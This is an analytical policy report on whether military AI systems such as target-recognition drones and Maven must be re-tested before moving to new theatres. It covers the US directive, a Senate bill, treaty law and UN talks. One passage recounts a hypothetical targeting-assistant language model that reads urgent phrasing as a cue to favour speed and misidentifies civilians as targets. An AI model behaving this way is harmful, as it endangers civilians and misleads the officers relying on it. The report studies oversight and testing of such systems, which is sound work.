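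The argument against a review is based on timing. The directive requires the new review before formal development and again before fielding. Nobody is developing the unchanged drone, and it has already been fielded, because the directive defines fielding as operational use. The flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs review also starts with a proposal to develop or field it. This narrower reading fits the wording better, although the broader one explains the list better. The department could settle the matter with one sentence stating that use in a substantially different environment counts as a modification.

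Even without a new review, the owning service must arrange monitoring, and this rule clearly covers an unchanged drone. But the rule does not require a test before the move, so the service could notice the new environment only after the drone had been flying over snow for a month. The directive also sets no threshold for how large a change must be, sets no deadline for the extra tests, and does not require the service to stop using the weapon until they are finished.

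The commander's duty comes closer to requiring a test before the drone is used in new conditions. A cautious commander would conclude that using it in snow is inconsistent with tests done only in a desert, but a less cautious one could argue that no test has shown it to fail in snow. The directive requires training and doctrine that explain the weapon's limitations but does not require testers to give commanders a list of the conditions they tested.

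A missed test is more likely because the service that owns the drone does the monitoring while another organisation decides where to use it. The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval. The directive lets the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies ask for this advice, but it does not mention the other combatant commanders. The commander in Europe, who is most likely to know that the drone is going somewhere new, would have to ask through someone else.

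Under a defensible reading of the directive, the service could therefore monitor the drone, the commander could interpret "consistent with testing" loosely, and the drone could attack vehicles in snow without a new test.

### A retrained weapon

If engineers first retrain the drone on images of snow, they have changed the system, so it must be tested. The directive describes this testing in terms that suit programmed rules better than learned models. Testers look for new "operating states", each of which needs its own tests. They also examine the state transition matrix, which describes the system's ability to move between states. Changes to that matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system.

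The drone's states might be searching, tracking and attacking. A new rule that let it go straight from searching to attacking would change the matrix. Retraining usually would not, because the states and permitted transitions would stay the same, but the drone could now attack one in ten of the tractors it tracks instead of one in a thousand. The requirement to test any change still applies, but its stated purpose is to protect critical safety features, so testers would need to treat the ability to reject tractors as one of those features.

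The retrained drone may also need a new senior review, depending partly on what counts as a different algorithm. The program that runs the model may be identical, and the size of the change in the model's parameters is a poor guide, as Nguyen and colleagues' drone detector showed. The officials should judge the difference by comparing test results from the two versions.

A full review of every version would be impractical if engineers retrained the drone each week. The directive requires a new review only when the weapon falls outside the earlier approval, so the officials could approve a retraining procedure in advance, along with the theatres it covers and the tests that each version must pass. A version trained for any other theatre would need a new review.

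### Software that only advises

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, as well as unarmed vehicles and aircraft. It therefore does not apply to the Navy's mine-hunting vehicles or to decision-support systems such as Maven. Other policies on testing and acquisition may apply, but Directive 3000.09 did not require anyone to check Maven before the Iran campaign.

It can be hard to tell which systems the directive covers. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that find possible targets, point them out to operators and prioritize selected targets. The same recognition model could be covered as part of a missile launcher but excluded on a headquarters server, even if officers in both places use it to choose targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Tan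 (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

A broader definition need not overwhelm senior officials with reviews. Under the present rules, a kill chain that included Maven would count as a semi-autonomous weapon if people still selected every target. It would be exempt from senior review, but the services would have to test changes to it and monitor its environment. This seems reasonable for software that helps choose thousands of targets.

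Language models currently fall outside the directive. Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The department's 2024 manual on operational testing also excludes generative AI, so neither the directive nor the manual would cover a planning assistant built on a language model and moved from Europe to the Pacific.

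### The order to revise the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the revision on 5 June, with a deadline of 3 September. The department does not appear to have published a new text by early December, and whether it met the deadline is not publicly known. The 2023 version therefore remains the latest public statement of when moving a system requires a new review or test.

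The memorandum also orders a yearly review of the directive. CSIS notes that the policy has never had a fixed revision cycle. Because the review covers the policy rather than each weapon, it would not by itself reveal that an approved drone had moved to a new theatre, but it would give officials a regular opportunity to close gaps in the wording.

The administration argues that earlier governments slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and became dependent on single suppliers while rivals kept developing and deploying their own systems. It wants agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and give personnel the most advanced models without delay. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar case for weapons in general in November 2025, saying "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster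 risks outrunning its own oversight*.

Slow delivery can lead to deaths, as it did when the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day late. But a fault that testers miss before a move turns from an acquisition problem into an operational risk for the first unit that uses the weapon in the new theatre, and for any civilians nearby. Hegseth's exchange works best when the alternative is an older weapon that would put troops in more danger, and commanders can judge that only if someone has tested both weapons under local conditions.

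The memorandum requires the AI that agencies adopt to be reliable and robust, and it defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". This is a good reason for a new directive to require tests before a system is moved to a new theatre, although the memorandum does not mandate that requirement. Defence and intelligence leaders also had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. A planned roadmap for computing facilities is to include a test range for such systems, if Congress provides the money.

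Officials disagree about how much the directive needs to change. Michael Horowitz, whom the Biden administration asked to update it in 2022, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the present text was drafted to adapt to new technologies. He was less worried about the revision than some because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, expected any policy to be out of date within six months. The gap for an unchanged weapon would exist even if AI stopped improving.

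A Pentagon official also told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator had always been "in the loop". The 2023 text, however, requires only appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and it allows weapons that select and engage targets without further human input. The tests matter more for such weapons because there may be nobody who can catch a recognition error before the weapon attacks.

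The revision also has to account for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, with "service-like authorities". If the command both owned drones and sent them to different theatres, it could arrange the monitoring and know about each move in advance, but it would also be under pressure to field weapons quickly. A new directive should state whether the command has the duties of an owner, a user or both, and who outside it can order a test.

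### Senator Gallego's questions

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, asking for answers to six questions by 26 June (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, how the department would balance speed against the risk of enemy manipulation, and what staff it had to reduce civilian harm. He had not received a reply when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week, before the deadline.

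None of Gallego's questions is directly about re-testing after a move, but three depend on where a weapon is. He asked how the department would protect civilians in host countries, whether allies receive briefings when autonomous weapons enter or cross their territory, and whether enemies might exploit an accident there to undermine American access to bases. He feared that an enemy might cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon the department had fielded too quickly.

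Differences in civilian and allied vehicles are a good reason to count a change of host country as a change of environment, even if the terrain is similar. Testers can include attempts to make both kinds of vehicle look like targets. Commanders also have to consider the political consequences of a mistake. Killing an ally's soldiers by mistake may lead to the closure of the bases from which the weapon operates, so the same error rate can be acceptable in one country and not in another.

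Gallego credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons are "geographically delimited in use". In each engagement, the weapon must complete the attack within the area and time that the commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. This limit can keep a drone inside a particular valley, but it does not help the drone distinguish a tank from a tractor there, so it cannot replace a limit on the theatres in which commanders may use the weapon.

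His question about friendly fire also covered targets recommended by decision-support systems. The 2023 directive excludes such systems, so it does not address that part of his question.

### The Coons–Reed bill

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two other Democratic senators (Coons and Reed, 2026), would put much of the directive into law. The department can rewrite a directive by itself, but not remove a rule that Congress has enacted. The bill would require the under secretary for research and engineering to verify autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence capabilities" before prototyping or formal development and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would be consulted on the second verification.

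Each verification would be valid for three years, after which a fielded system would have to go through the review again as if it had never been deployed. This improves on the directive, which sets no expiry date for approvals, so an unmodified weapon may never be reviewed again.

Three years is still a long time for a weapon that can be moved to a new theatre in a day. If the desert drone passed in January 2027 and moved to Europe in March, its verification would remain valid until January 2030. If it moved at a random point in the three years, it would wait an average of 18 months for its next review. If engineers updated the drone every week, they would produce about 156 versions over the three years. The bill separates weapons whose failure would pose little risk to life from those whose failure would pose a moderate to high risk, but it sets the same three-year period for both.

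The bill's rule on variants is weaker than the directive's. It would treat a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system as verified too, but it doesn't define that phrase and leaves out the directive's list of algorithms, missions, environments, targets and countermeasures. A drone retrained for snow has the same airframe and nearly all the same code as the desert version, so its developers could plausibly call it substantially similar. Coons and Reed could fix this by adding the directive's list and stating that a difference in any of the five can prevent a variant from being covered by the original system's verification.

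The bill provides some protection against a long chain of variants. The original system must itself have been through a review, so a variant that counts as verified without its own review could not clearly pass that status to the next. But the bill does not specify whether the variant's three years begin when it is fielded or when the original was verified.

The bill would also require monitoring for changes in the operational environment, data inputs and use. A separate provision copies the directive's rule that the owner must identify when a new environment calls for more testing. Like the directive, neither provision requires testing before the system is moved. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would be responsible for ensuring that the monitoring is in place, so Congress would at least have one person to question about it.

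Under the directive, a supervised defensive weapon such as Patriot can skip the senior review but must still be tested. The bill would exempt such weapons from its general policy on AI, and therefore from its testing requirements, which apply only to systems covered by that policy. The directive's tests would still apply while it remained in force, but the bill would not prevent a later revision from removing them.

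It is also unclear whether the bill would cover Maven. The bill's reviews apply to AI capabilities as well as weapons, and a failure of Maven could severely affect a mission, which would put it in the higher-risk group of AI capabilities. But the bill exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Lawyers could argue that Maven is one of these, or that it only advises and so is neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous. If Congress wants decision-support systems re-tested, it should name them in the bill.

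### The defence authorisation acts

The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual defence policy law that Congress passed and that took effect in December 2025, requires the department to set up a cross-functional team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. The framework could cover models that only give advice, and it would help with redeployment if it recorded the conditions of each assessment and treated a new theatre as a reason to repeat it.

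NOTUS described the Senate's version of the 2027 act in June 2026, before it reached the floor. That version would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch and restrict its use for domestic surveillance and for attacks without appropriate human judgement. These prohibitions closely resemble those in Coons and Reed's bill. The Senate text would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress.

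Incident reports would be useful if they included the theatre, the weather and the software version. Congress could then see whether failures are more common after a system moves to a new theatre. However, the reports could only help prevent later incidents.

### The office that directs the tests

Much of the directive's re-testing depends on the office of the director of operational test and evaluation, which independently oversees the services' tests. The director decides what data the services collect after initial operational testing and when a changed system needs further tests. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. According to Defense News, his memo projected savings of $300 million a year. The office was back up to 45 positions by September 2025.

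The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. Even so, it had nearly four programmes for every civilian position, up from about two before the cuts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they were responsible for more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO did not identify a case in which this had happened.

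The office lacked expertise in several areas, including electronic warfare, and jamming is among the conditions most likely to differ in a new theatre. It closed two directorates, one of which had handled policy and emerging technologies. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that a separate office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026.

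Some programmes left the oversight list because their testing was complete. That makes sense if a weapon stays where it is, but a commander may later want to move a weapon that has been tested and fielded. The armed service must still test and monitor it, since the directive's rules apply whether or not a weapon is on the list. However, the independent office may have nobody following the programme who would notice the move or question a decision not to test.

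Weapons on the faster "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual acquisition steps, get even less independent oversight. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Staff worried that the services might use this route to avoid legally required tests.

The Coons–Reed bill would add to the office's work. The department's 378 reported uses of AI are more than twice the number of programmes on the oversight list. Even if the bill covered only a quarter of them, the director would have about 95 more systems to follow, though some may already be on the list. Congress would have to provide more staff or let the office concentrate on weapons and on software that helps choose targets.

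Re-testing after a move also requires the earlier results. When work stopped on a support contract, the office's access to test data was disrupted for about two months. Defense News reports that GAO asked whether the office needs its own repository instead of relying on a contractor-managed system.

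## The proposal to re-test before every redeployment, and the duty of legal review

Neither the American directive nor the bill that would put much of it into law clearly requires a test before an unmodified system goes to a new theatre. In December 2024, a group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts recommended testing before every such move.

### The 22 model practices

The recommendation is one of 22 in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a white paper that took nearly two years to write and is not binding on any state. According to the paper, it came out of a "track 2" dialogue, meaning unofficial talks among experts who do not represent their governments. Earlier meetings included academics and former officials with military, diplomatic, intelligence, computing, corporate and legal backgrounds, some of them from Russia.

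Two of the practices in *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation) cover moving a system to a new setting. One is to test the system before and after deployment, and "before every re-deployment to a different operational environment", until it is retired. The tests for a redeployment may differ in depth and breadth from the original ones. The other is to follow a rigorous process to find, analyse and remedy hazards before a system enters a new operational context, or when its present environment changes significantly. Plans should also set out how to update models in the field and what tactical units do in that process.

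A force needs both accuracy tests and hazard analyses. An accuracy test measures how often a system fails at the tasks testers chose. A hazard analysis starts from what could go wrong, so it can uncover problems that no accuracy test covers, such as a target list that still records a school as part of a military base. It also obliges someone to fix the problems it finds, whereas the Army did not fix the problem when tests showed Patriot misclassifying tracks.

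The proposal is loosely worded. The experts wrote that testing "should" happen before a redeployment, but that test data "must" come from conditions as close as possible to those of operations. They do not specify who orders the test, what result counts as a pass, or what to do about a hazard that cannot be fixed in time. For generative AI in critical systems, they want errors kept within "negligible limits" but leave each state to define those limits. CNAS's summary of the redeployment practice mentions only that testing is a continual process, so people who read only the summary will miss the clause about moving a system.

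It is encouraging that American and Chinese experts could agree on this text. But their governments, which would have to delay deployments to follow it, might be less willing to agree.

### The argument for testing before every move

The case for the redeployment practice has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system's performance depends on the environment in which it works.
2. Nobody can reliably foresee how much performance a particular move will cost.
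3. The resulting errors can do grave harm.
4. A force therefore needs evidence from the new environment before it relies on the system there.

Good evidence shows that performance depends on the environment, including the reported fall in Maven's accuracy between Afghanistan and the Philippines. Some changes reduce performance much less, as Liu and colleagues found when they switched radar frequency bands. The evidence supports checking every move without assuming that every move is harmful.

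The loss is hard to foresee, partly for practical reasons. The US Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that rapid changes to a system's configuration are one reason it is hard to generalise from particular tests. Learned models also fail for reasons that people don't expect. Kwik cites an experiment that shows this in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2025), a paper for the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague. Researchers put a grey texture on a picture of a tabby cat, and classifiers called it an elephant, although people still saw a cat.

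The premise that failures are hard to anticipate is weaker for programmed systems, since engineers could write a formula for Patriot's clock error. It also creates a problem for the conclusion, because a test before the move may miss such failures too. Testing detects large losses of accuracy well but often misses rare failures. A few dozen local images would have exposed the fall in accuracy in the Philippines, but a failure that occurs once in 1,000 encounters has a 74% chance of never appearing in 300 trials.

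The practices cover all AI-enabled military systems, but the premise about grave harm is true only of some, such as weapons and software that helps choose targets, and not of a tool that predicts demand for spare parts. Requiring a full test of every system would be excessive, but under the provision on depth, a force could check the spare-parts tool in an afternoon.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that waiting for evidence does less harm than acting without it. The experts invoke the precautionary principle and recommend "caution, pause, and review" until states have more experience with military AI. A pause can also be dangerous if the system would have protected people in the meantime.

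### When delay costs lives

Suppose an automatic air defence system has a 90% chance of working in a new theatre. If it works, it would save two lives a day. If it does not, it would kill five people a day by hitting friendly or civilian aircraft. If the force skips the test and takes 30 days to notice a failure, the expected loss is 0.1 × 5 × 30 = 15 lives. A test that always finds the failure would prevent this loss, but each day of testing delays a system that probably works, for an expected loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 lives. The test is therefore worth doing if it takes no more than about eight days.

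If good monitoring would reveal the failure in three days instead of 30, the expected loss from skipping the test falls to 1.5 lives, and even a one-day test is expected to lose slightly more lives than it saves. A force that monitors its systems closely can therefore justify shorter tests.

These numbers are invented, and commanders would have to guess the real ones. Soldiers benefit from speed while the passengers of a misidentified airliner bear the risk, and the law of war does not let a commander simply subtract the lives lost in one group from the lives saved in the other. Still, the calculation suggests that an emergency usually justifies shortening a test before it justifies skipping one.

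Re-tests could be graded by how much conditions will change. For a move within the same region and season, testers might review the earlier results and run the model on a few dozen local images. For a move from desert to snow-covered forest, they would repeat the recognition tests and the trials with crews. Someone other than the commander who wants the system should choose the grade, because the lightest one will always be the most convenient. The US Department of Defense's developmental test office accepts the need for such choices. It says comprehensive testing is unrealistic but evaluation is still crucial, and it wants testers to gather evidence at the points in development where they will learn most from it.

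If there is no time even for a short test, a commander can restrict the system's first use. Kwik gives an invented example in which autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation, because patterns on local clothing cause the model to make errors when viewed from a particular angle. One commander grounds the drones. Another flies them only where reconnaissance has found no local civilians, and a third uses them only against enemy counterattacks in places without such civilians. Kwik accepts all three responses but rejects a fourth, flying wherever nobody is wearing the distinctive clothing. Reports from the field show only that the victims were local civilians, and nobody there has confirmed that the clothing is the cause.

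The same reasoning applies to a system's first days in a new theatre, when nobody yet knows what will cause it to make errors. Restrictions should start broad, and commanders should relax them only as evidence comes in. That evidence comes from real operations, however, so the people nearby bear the risk. As with Maven, this approach suits video analysis much better than attacks.

### Missing data and an enemy who adapts

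A force may have no data from the theatre before it arrives, because there are few opportunities to record military targets and adversaries try to prevent it. The experts acknowledge this and suggest supplementing real data with synthetic data. They also want test plans to specify how testers will validate their simulations. But a simulation contains only what its makers put in, so Kwik's clothing patterns would appear only if someone had already thought to include them and show them from the right angle.

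However, testers can usually get some relevant data. A force may have no pictures of enemy launchers in snow, but allies and commercial satellites can supply plenty of images of local buses and tractors. Testers can use these to measure false alarms before the move, even if they cannot yet measure missed targets. If they cannot get even those images, the commander knows that there is no local evidence of how the system performs and can restrict its use.

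Another objection is that the results will soon be out of date because the enemy will adapt. This is true of decoys and camouflage, but much less so of the winter, the terrain and most civilian traffic, which do not change in order to defeat the system. For what the enemy does control, the experts recommend "red teams" that attack the system's assumptions before deployment. Such teams will find some weaknesses but not all, and Kwik points out that an attacker needs only one that the defender does not know about and so cannot counter.

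An adaptive enemy is a reason to test more often. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, calls a single check before deployment "dangerously insufficient" because both the enemy's tactics and the environment change. Callahan works for Scale AI, which builds tools for evaluating models and so has a commercial interest in frequent testing. The argument is still sound, though Callahan admits that sending field data back to developers can disrupt the pace of operations.

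### What counts as a different environment

The experts do not define a "different operational environment". Two neighbouring valleys differ, and the same valley differs between January and June. Requiring a test for every difference would make the system impossible to use, but commanders who are free to decide which differences count may decide that none do. The phrase "substantially differ" in the American directive has a similar problem.

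A rule can work without a sharp natural boundary. Traffic laws, for example, tell drivers when to switch on their headlights even though night falls gradually. A force could require a re-test whenever it expects conditions outside a system's operating envelope. Officials moving a system from Kuwait to Estonia would then check whether its test record includes snow, and would not have to settle whether the two countries are "different".

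This rule adds weight to the experts' advice that test plans explain how results will reach commanders and civilian leaders. Callahan also argues that commanders need to know a system's validated limits. Callahan's example is that software for targeting at sea needs different test scenarios from software for planning in dense cities. Even a good record will omit differences that nobody thought to write down, so it cannot replace the search for new hazards.

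### Article 36 and weapons already in service

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war, requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would violate their international obligations. They must do this during its "study, development, acquisition or adoption". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Kwik reports a growing consensus that customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty, contains a basic duty to ensure that weapons can be used lawfully. Many consider this duty less extensive than Article 36. Many states carry out no reviews, and few publish how they conduct them.

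Moving an unchanged weapon probably does not trigger Article 36, because the state has already adopted the weapon and a move repeats none of the four stages. An ally that buys the desert drone from the earlier example must review it, because the weapon is new to that state. Oddly, the original owner can send its own drones to the same ally's territory without a new review. A lawyer could argue that the move creates a new "method of warfare", but it is hard to describe searching for tanks over snow as a different method from searching for them over sand.

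The original review may not cover the new theatre either. On a common reading of Article 36, reviewers judge a weapon by "its normal expected use at the time the evaluation is conducted". If they expected it to be used in the desert, a state could hold a valid legal review that does not address use in snow, yet have no clear duty to conduct another.

Retraining looks more like a modification, and Kwik collects several states' rules that could apply to it. Australia reviews "adaptations and modifications of existing weapons", which would cover many retrained models but not a system that is only moved. Britain reviews a system again after any change in its "use or capability", so a British lawyer could argue that a new theatre is a change in use. Belgium re-evaluates a weapon if pertinent new information appears after the review. Kwik presents this rule as part of development, but its wording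 would also cover a bad test result from a new theatre.

It is less clear when gradual retraining amounts to a modification. A model that keeps learning in use may change a little every day, and the 22 practices warn that it could enter "untested states". Some writers fear that a legal review of such a model becomes invalid as soon as it enters service. Kwik thinks this concern is often overstated, because changing individual parameters does not fundamentally alter how a model behaves. Nguyen and colleagues' drone detector is a reason for more caution, because it lost most of its earlier ability after a small change in its parameters. Reviewers would do better to use test results to decide when a new review is needed.

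Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only advises people is a "means or method of warfare". If it is not, a state can adopt a system like Maven without review under Article 36. Kwik assumes reviews should extend to such software but does not try to settle the question.

Article 57 of the same protocol may be a better legal basis for testing before a move. It requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations, whether or not the weapon is new. A commander who knows that nobody has tested a drone in snow, and who has time to arrange a test, would struggle to show that they took every feasible precaution. But what counts as "feasible" is a matter of judgement, and a commander in the field depends on others to carry out the test.

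Kwik notes that if a risk was knowable but the commander did not know of it, a court cannot establish the mental element of a crime. Kwik's paper assumes that commanders act in good faith, but a less scrupulous commander would be legally safer using an untested system than a system with a bad test result. A firm rule requiring the test would remove this incentive to avoid testing.

### Iterative assessment

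The drones in Kwik's example had passed extensive tests, including tests with typical regional clothing. People's knowledge of the drones then changed, but the drones and the region did not, so a rule triggered by modifications or moves would not have prompted a re-examination.

Kwik's second example is a language model that helps officers analyse targets. It had worked well in earlier tests and deployments. Under pressure, the officers phrase their questions urgently. The model treats the urgency as an instruction to put speed before accuracy and misidentifies civilians as targets. This failure also continues for a month.

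Kwik therefore proposes iterative assessment by both legal reviewers and commanders. The reviewers would treat every approval as provisional, actively collect data from operations, and impose new restrictions without procedural delay. Meanwhile, the commanders would track harm to civilians, share reports with neighbouring units and superiors, and restrict the system as soon as a pattern appeared. Kwik expects a formal legal review to take longer than a month, so the commanders would have to act first.

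Sharing reports matters because a single unit sees too few wrongful attacks to tell a higher error rate from chance. Suppose ten platoons each fly the drones for a month, and the error rate in the original tests implies an average of 0.2 wrongful attacks per platoon. At that rate, a platoon would have at least one about 18% of the time, so its commander might reasonably call it an accident. Ten or more across all ten platoons would happen by chance only about once in 20,000 such operations.

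Kwik would immediately suspend use of the language model. Engineers might later find the cause and tell officers to avoid words such as "faster". Kwik thinks it would still be prudent to retire the system and test it extensively, because a model that responds to urgency might also respond to anger or desperation.

The proposal would help when a system moves, because lessons learned about it elsewhere could be applied in the new location. A commander would have to act on a failure found in another unit's drones if both units' drones run the same algorithm, even if the commander's own have never failed. The experts' white paper goes further by suggesting international standards for investigating serious incidents, which could settle whether an investigation should take place beyond the country responsible.

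But with iterative assessment, forces learn from failures after they happen. Kwik recommends that the law should add it to testing and legal review. It would also require people and equipment that forces want for other operations. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan, who found that American assessments after strikes are often slow and incomplete. Most cover whether the attack achieved its objective and include little about civilians. States with few resources would find continuous monitoring especially hard, though they could require manufacturers to build recording functions into the systems they sell.

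### British policy, the Political Declaration and the UN drafts

National policies and political commitments can cover software that Article 36 may not. Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive published in November 2024, applies to AI throughout British defence from planning to use, including systems that are not weapons. The British rule on legal reviews is more specific than JSP 936 about changed conditions, because it lists a change in use as a trigger for review.

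The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Under the declaration, which is not legally binding, states should test military AI "within their well-defined uses and across their entire life-cycles". A new theatre could take a system outside its well-defined use, but the declaration does not expressly require a test before the move. States should also ensure that critical safety features have not degraded in models that learn or update continuously, but this provision does not address an unchanged model moved to a new theatre.

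At the UN, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so they would not apply to Maven or a planning assistant. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from December 2025, states that countries "should" review modifications that significantly affect a weapon's targeting functions or anticipated effects. It also calls for countries to understand the weapon's effects "in different circumstances" through testing, including realistic simulations.

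| Document | Wording on changed conditions | Does it cover an unchanged system in a new theatre? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 model practices (2024) | Test "before every re-deployment to a different operational environment" | Yes | Unofficial |
| Article 36 (1977) | Review a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" | Probably not | Binds parties to the protocol |
| British legal review policy | Review any change in "use or capability" | Arguably | National policy |
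| Political Declaration (2023) | Test "across their entire life-cycles" | Not expressly | Political commitment |
| UN working draft (December 2025) | Review "modifications" with "a significant impact" | Not through the review clause | Draft |

Another clause in the December draft may be more useful for an unchanged weapon. It would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. The clause would apply to every use, including the first in a new theatre. If nobody has tested a drone in snow, its owner may find it hard to argue that its choice of targets there can be anticipated. The draft also lists restrictions on a weapon's types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. Commanders could use all four for a cautious first deployment.

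By July 2026 the draft was more explicit about conditions. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep the provisions for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for targeting functions that are adequately predictable and reliable. The word "variable" is valuable because testing a weapon only in a desert would not satisfy it. But a state could still test a weapon in several environments before fielding it and then send it to one where it had not been tested.

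### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft circulated only the day before. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that the text had lost important paragraphs, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's chair told the same meeting that the agreed measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement gives states a reason to test in new conditions but does not specify when.

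States disagreed about what they had adopted. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Türkiye said, in a statement transcribed by the United Nations, that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument and that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards.

The convention's review conference then met in Geneva and reached its decision on 21 November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the group of experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigners, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating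 one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The convention works by consensus, so their opposition was enough to prevent a treaty mandate.

The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. For re-testing, the wording of the rules matters as much as whether they are binding, because a binding protocol that covered only modifications would still let a state send an unchanged weapon anywhere without a new test.

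The white paper suggests that governments consider which of its 22 practices could go into a legally or politically binding instrument. The redeployment practice is a good candidate because it bans no weapons and allows short tests for small changes. Enforcing it would be harder because states keep their test results secret. The paper proposes that states publish their legal review procedures and their criteria for how rigorous a test must be. Other governments could then see whether a state's rules require a test before redeployment, but not whether its forces carried one out.
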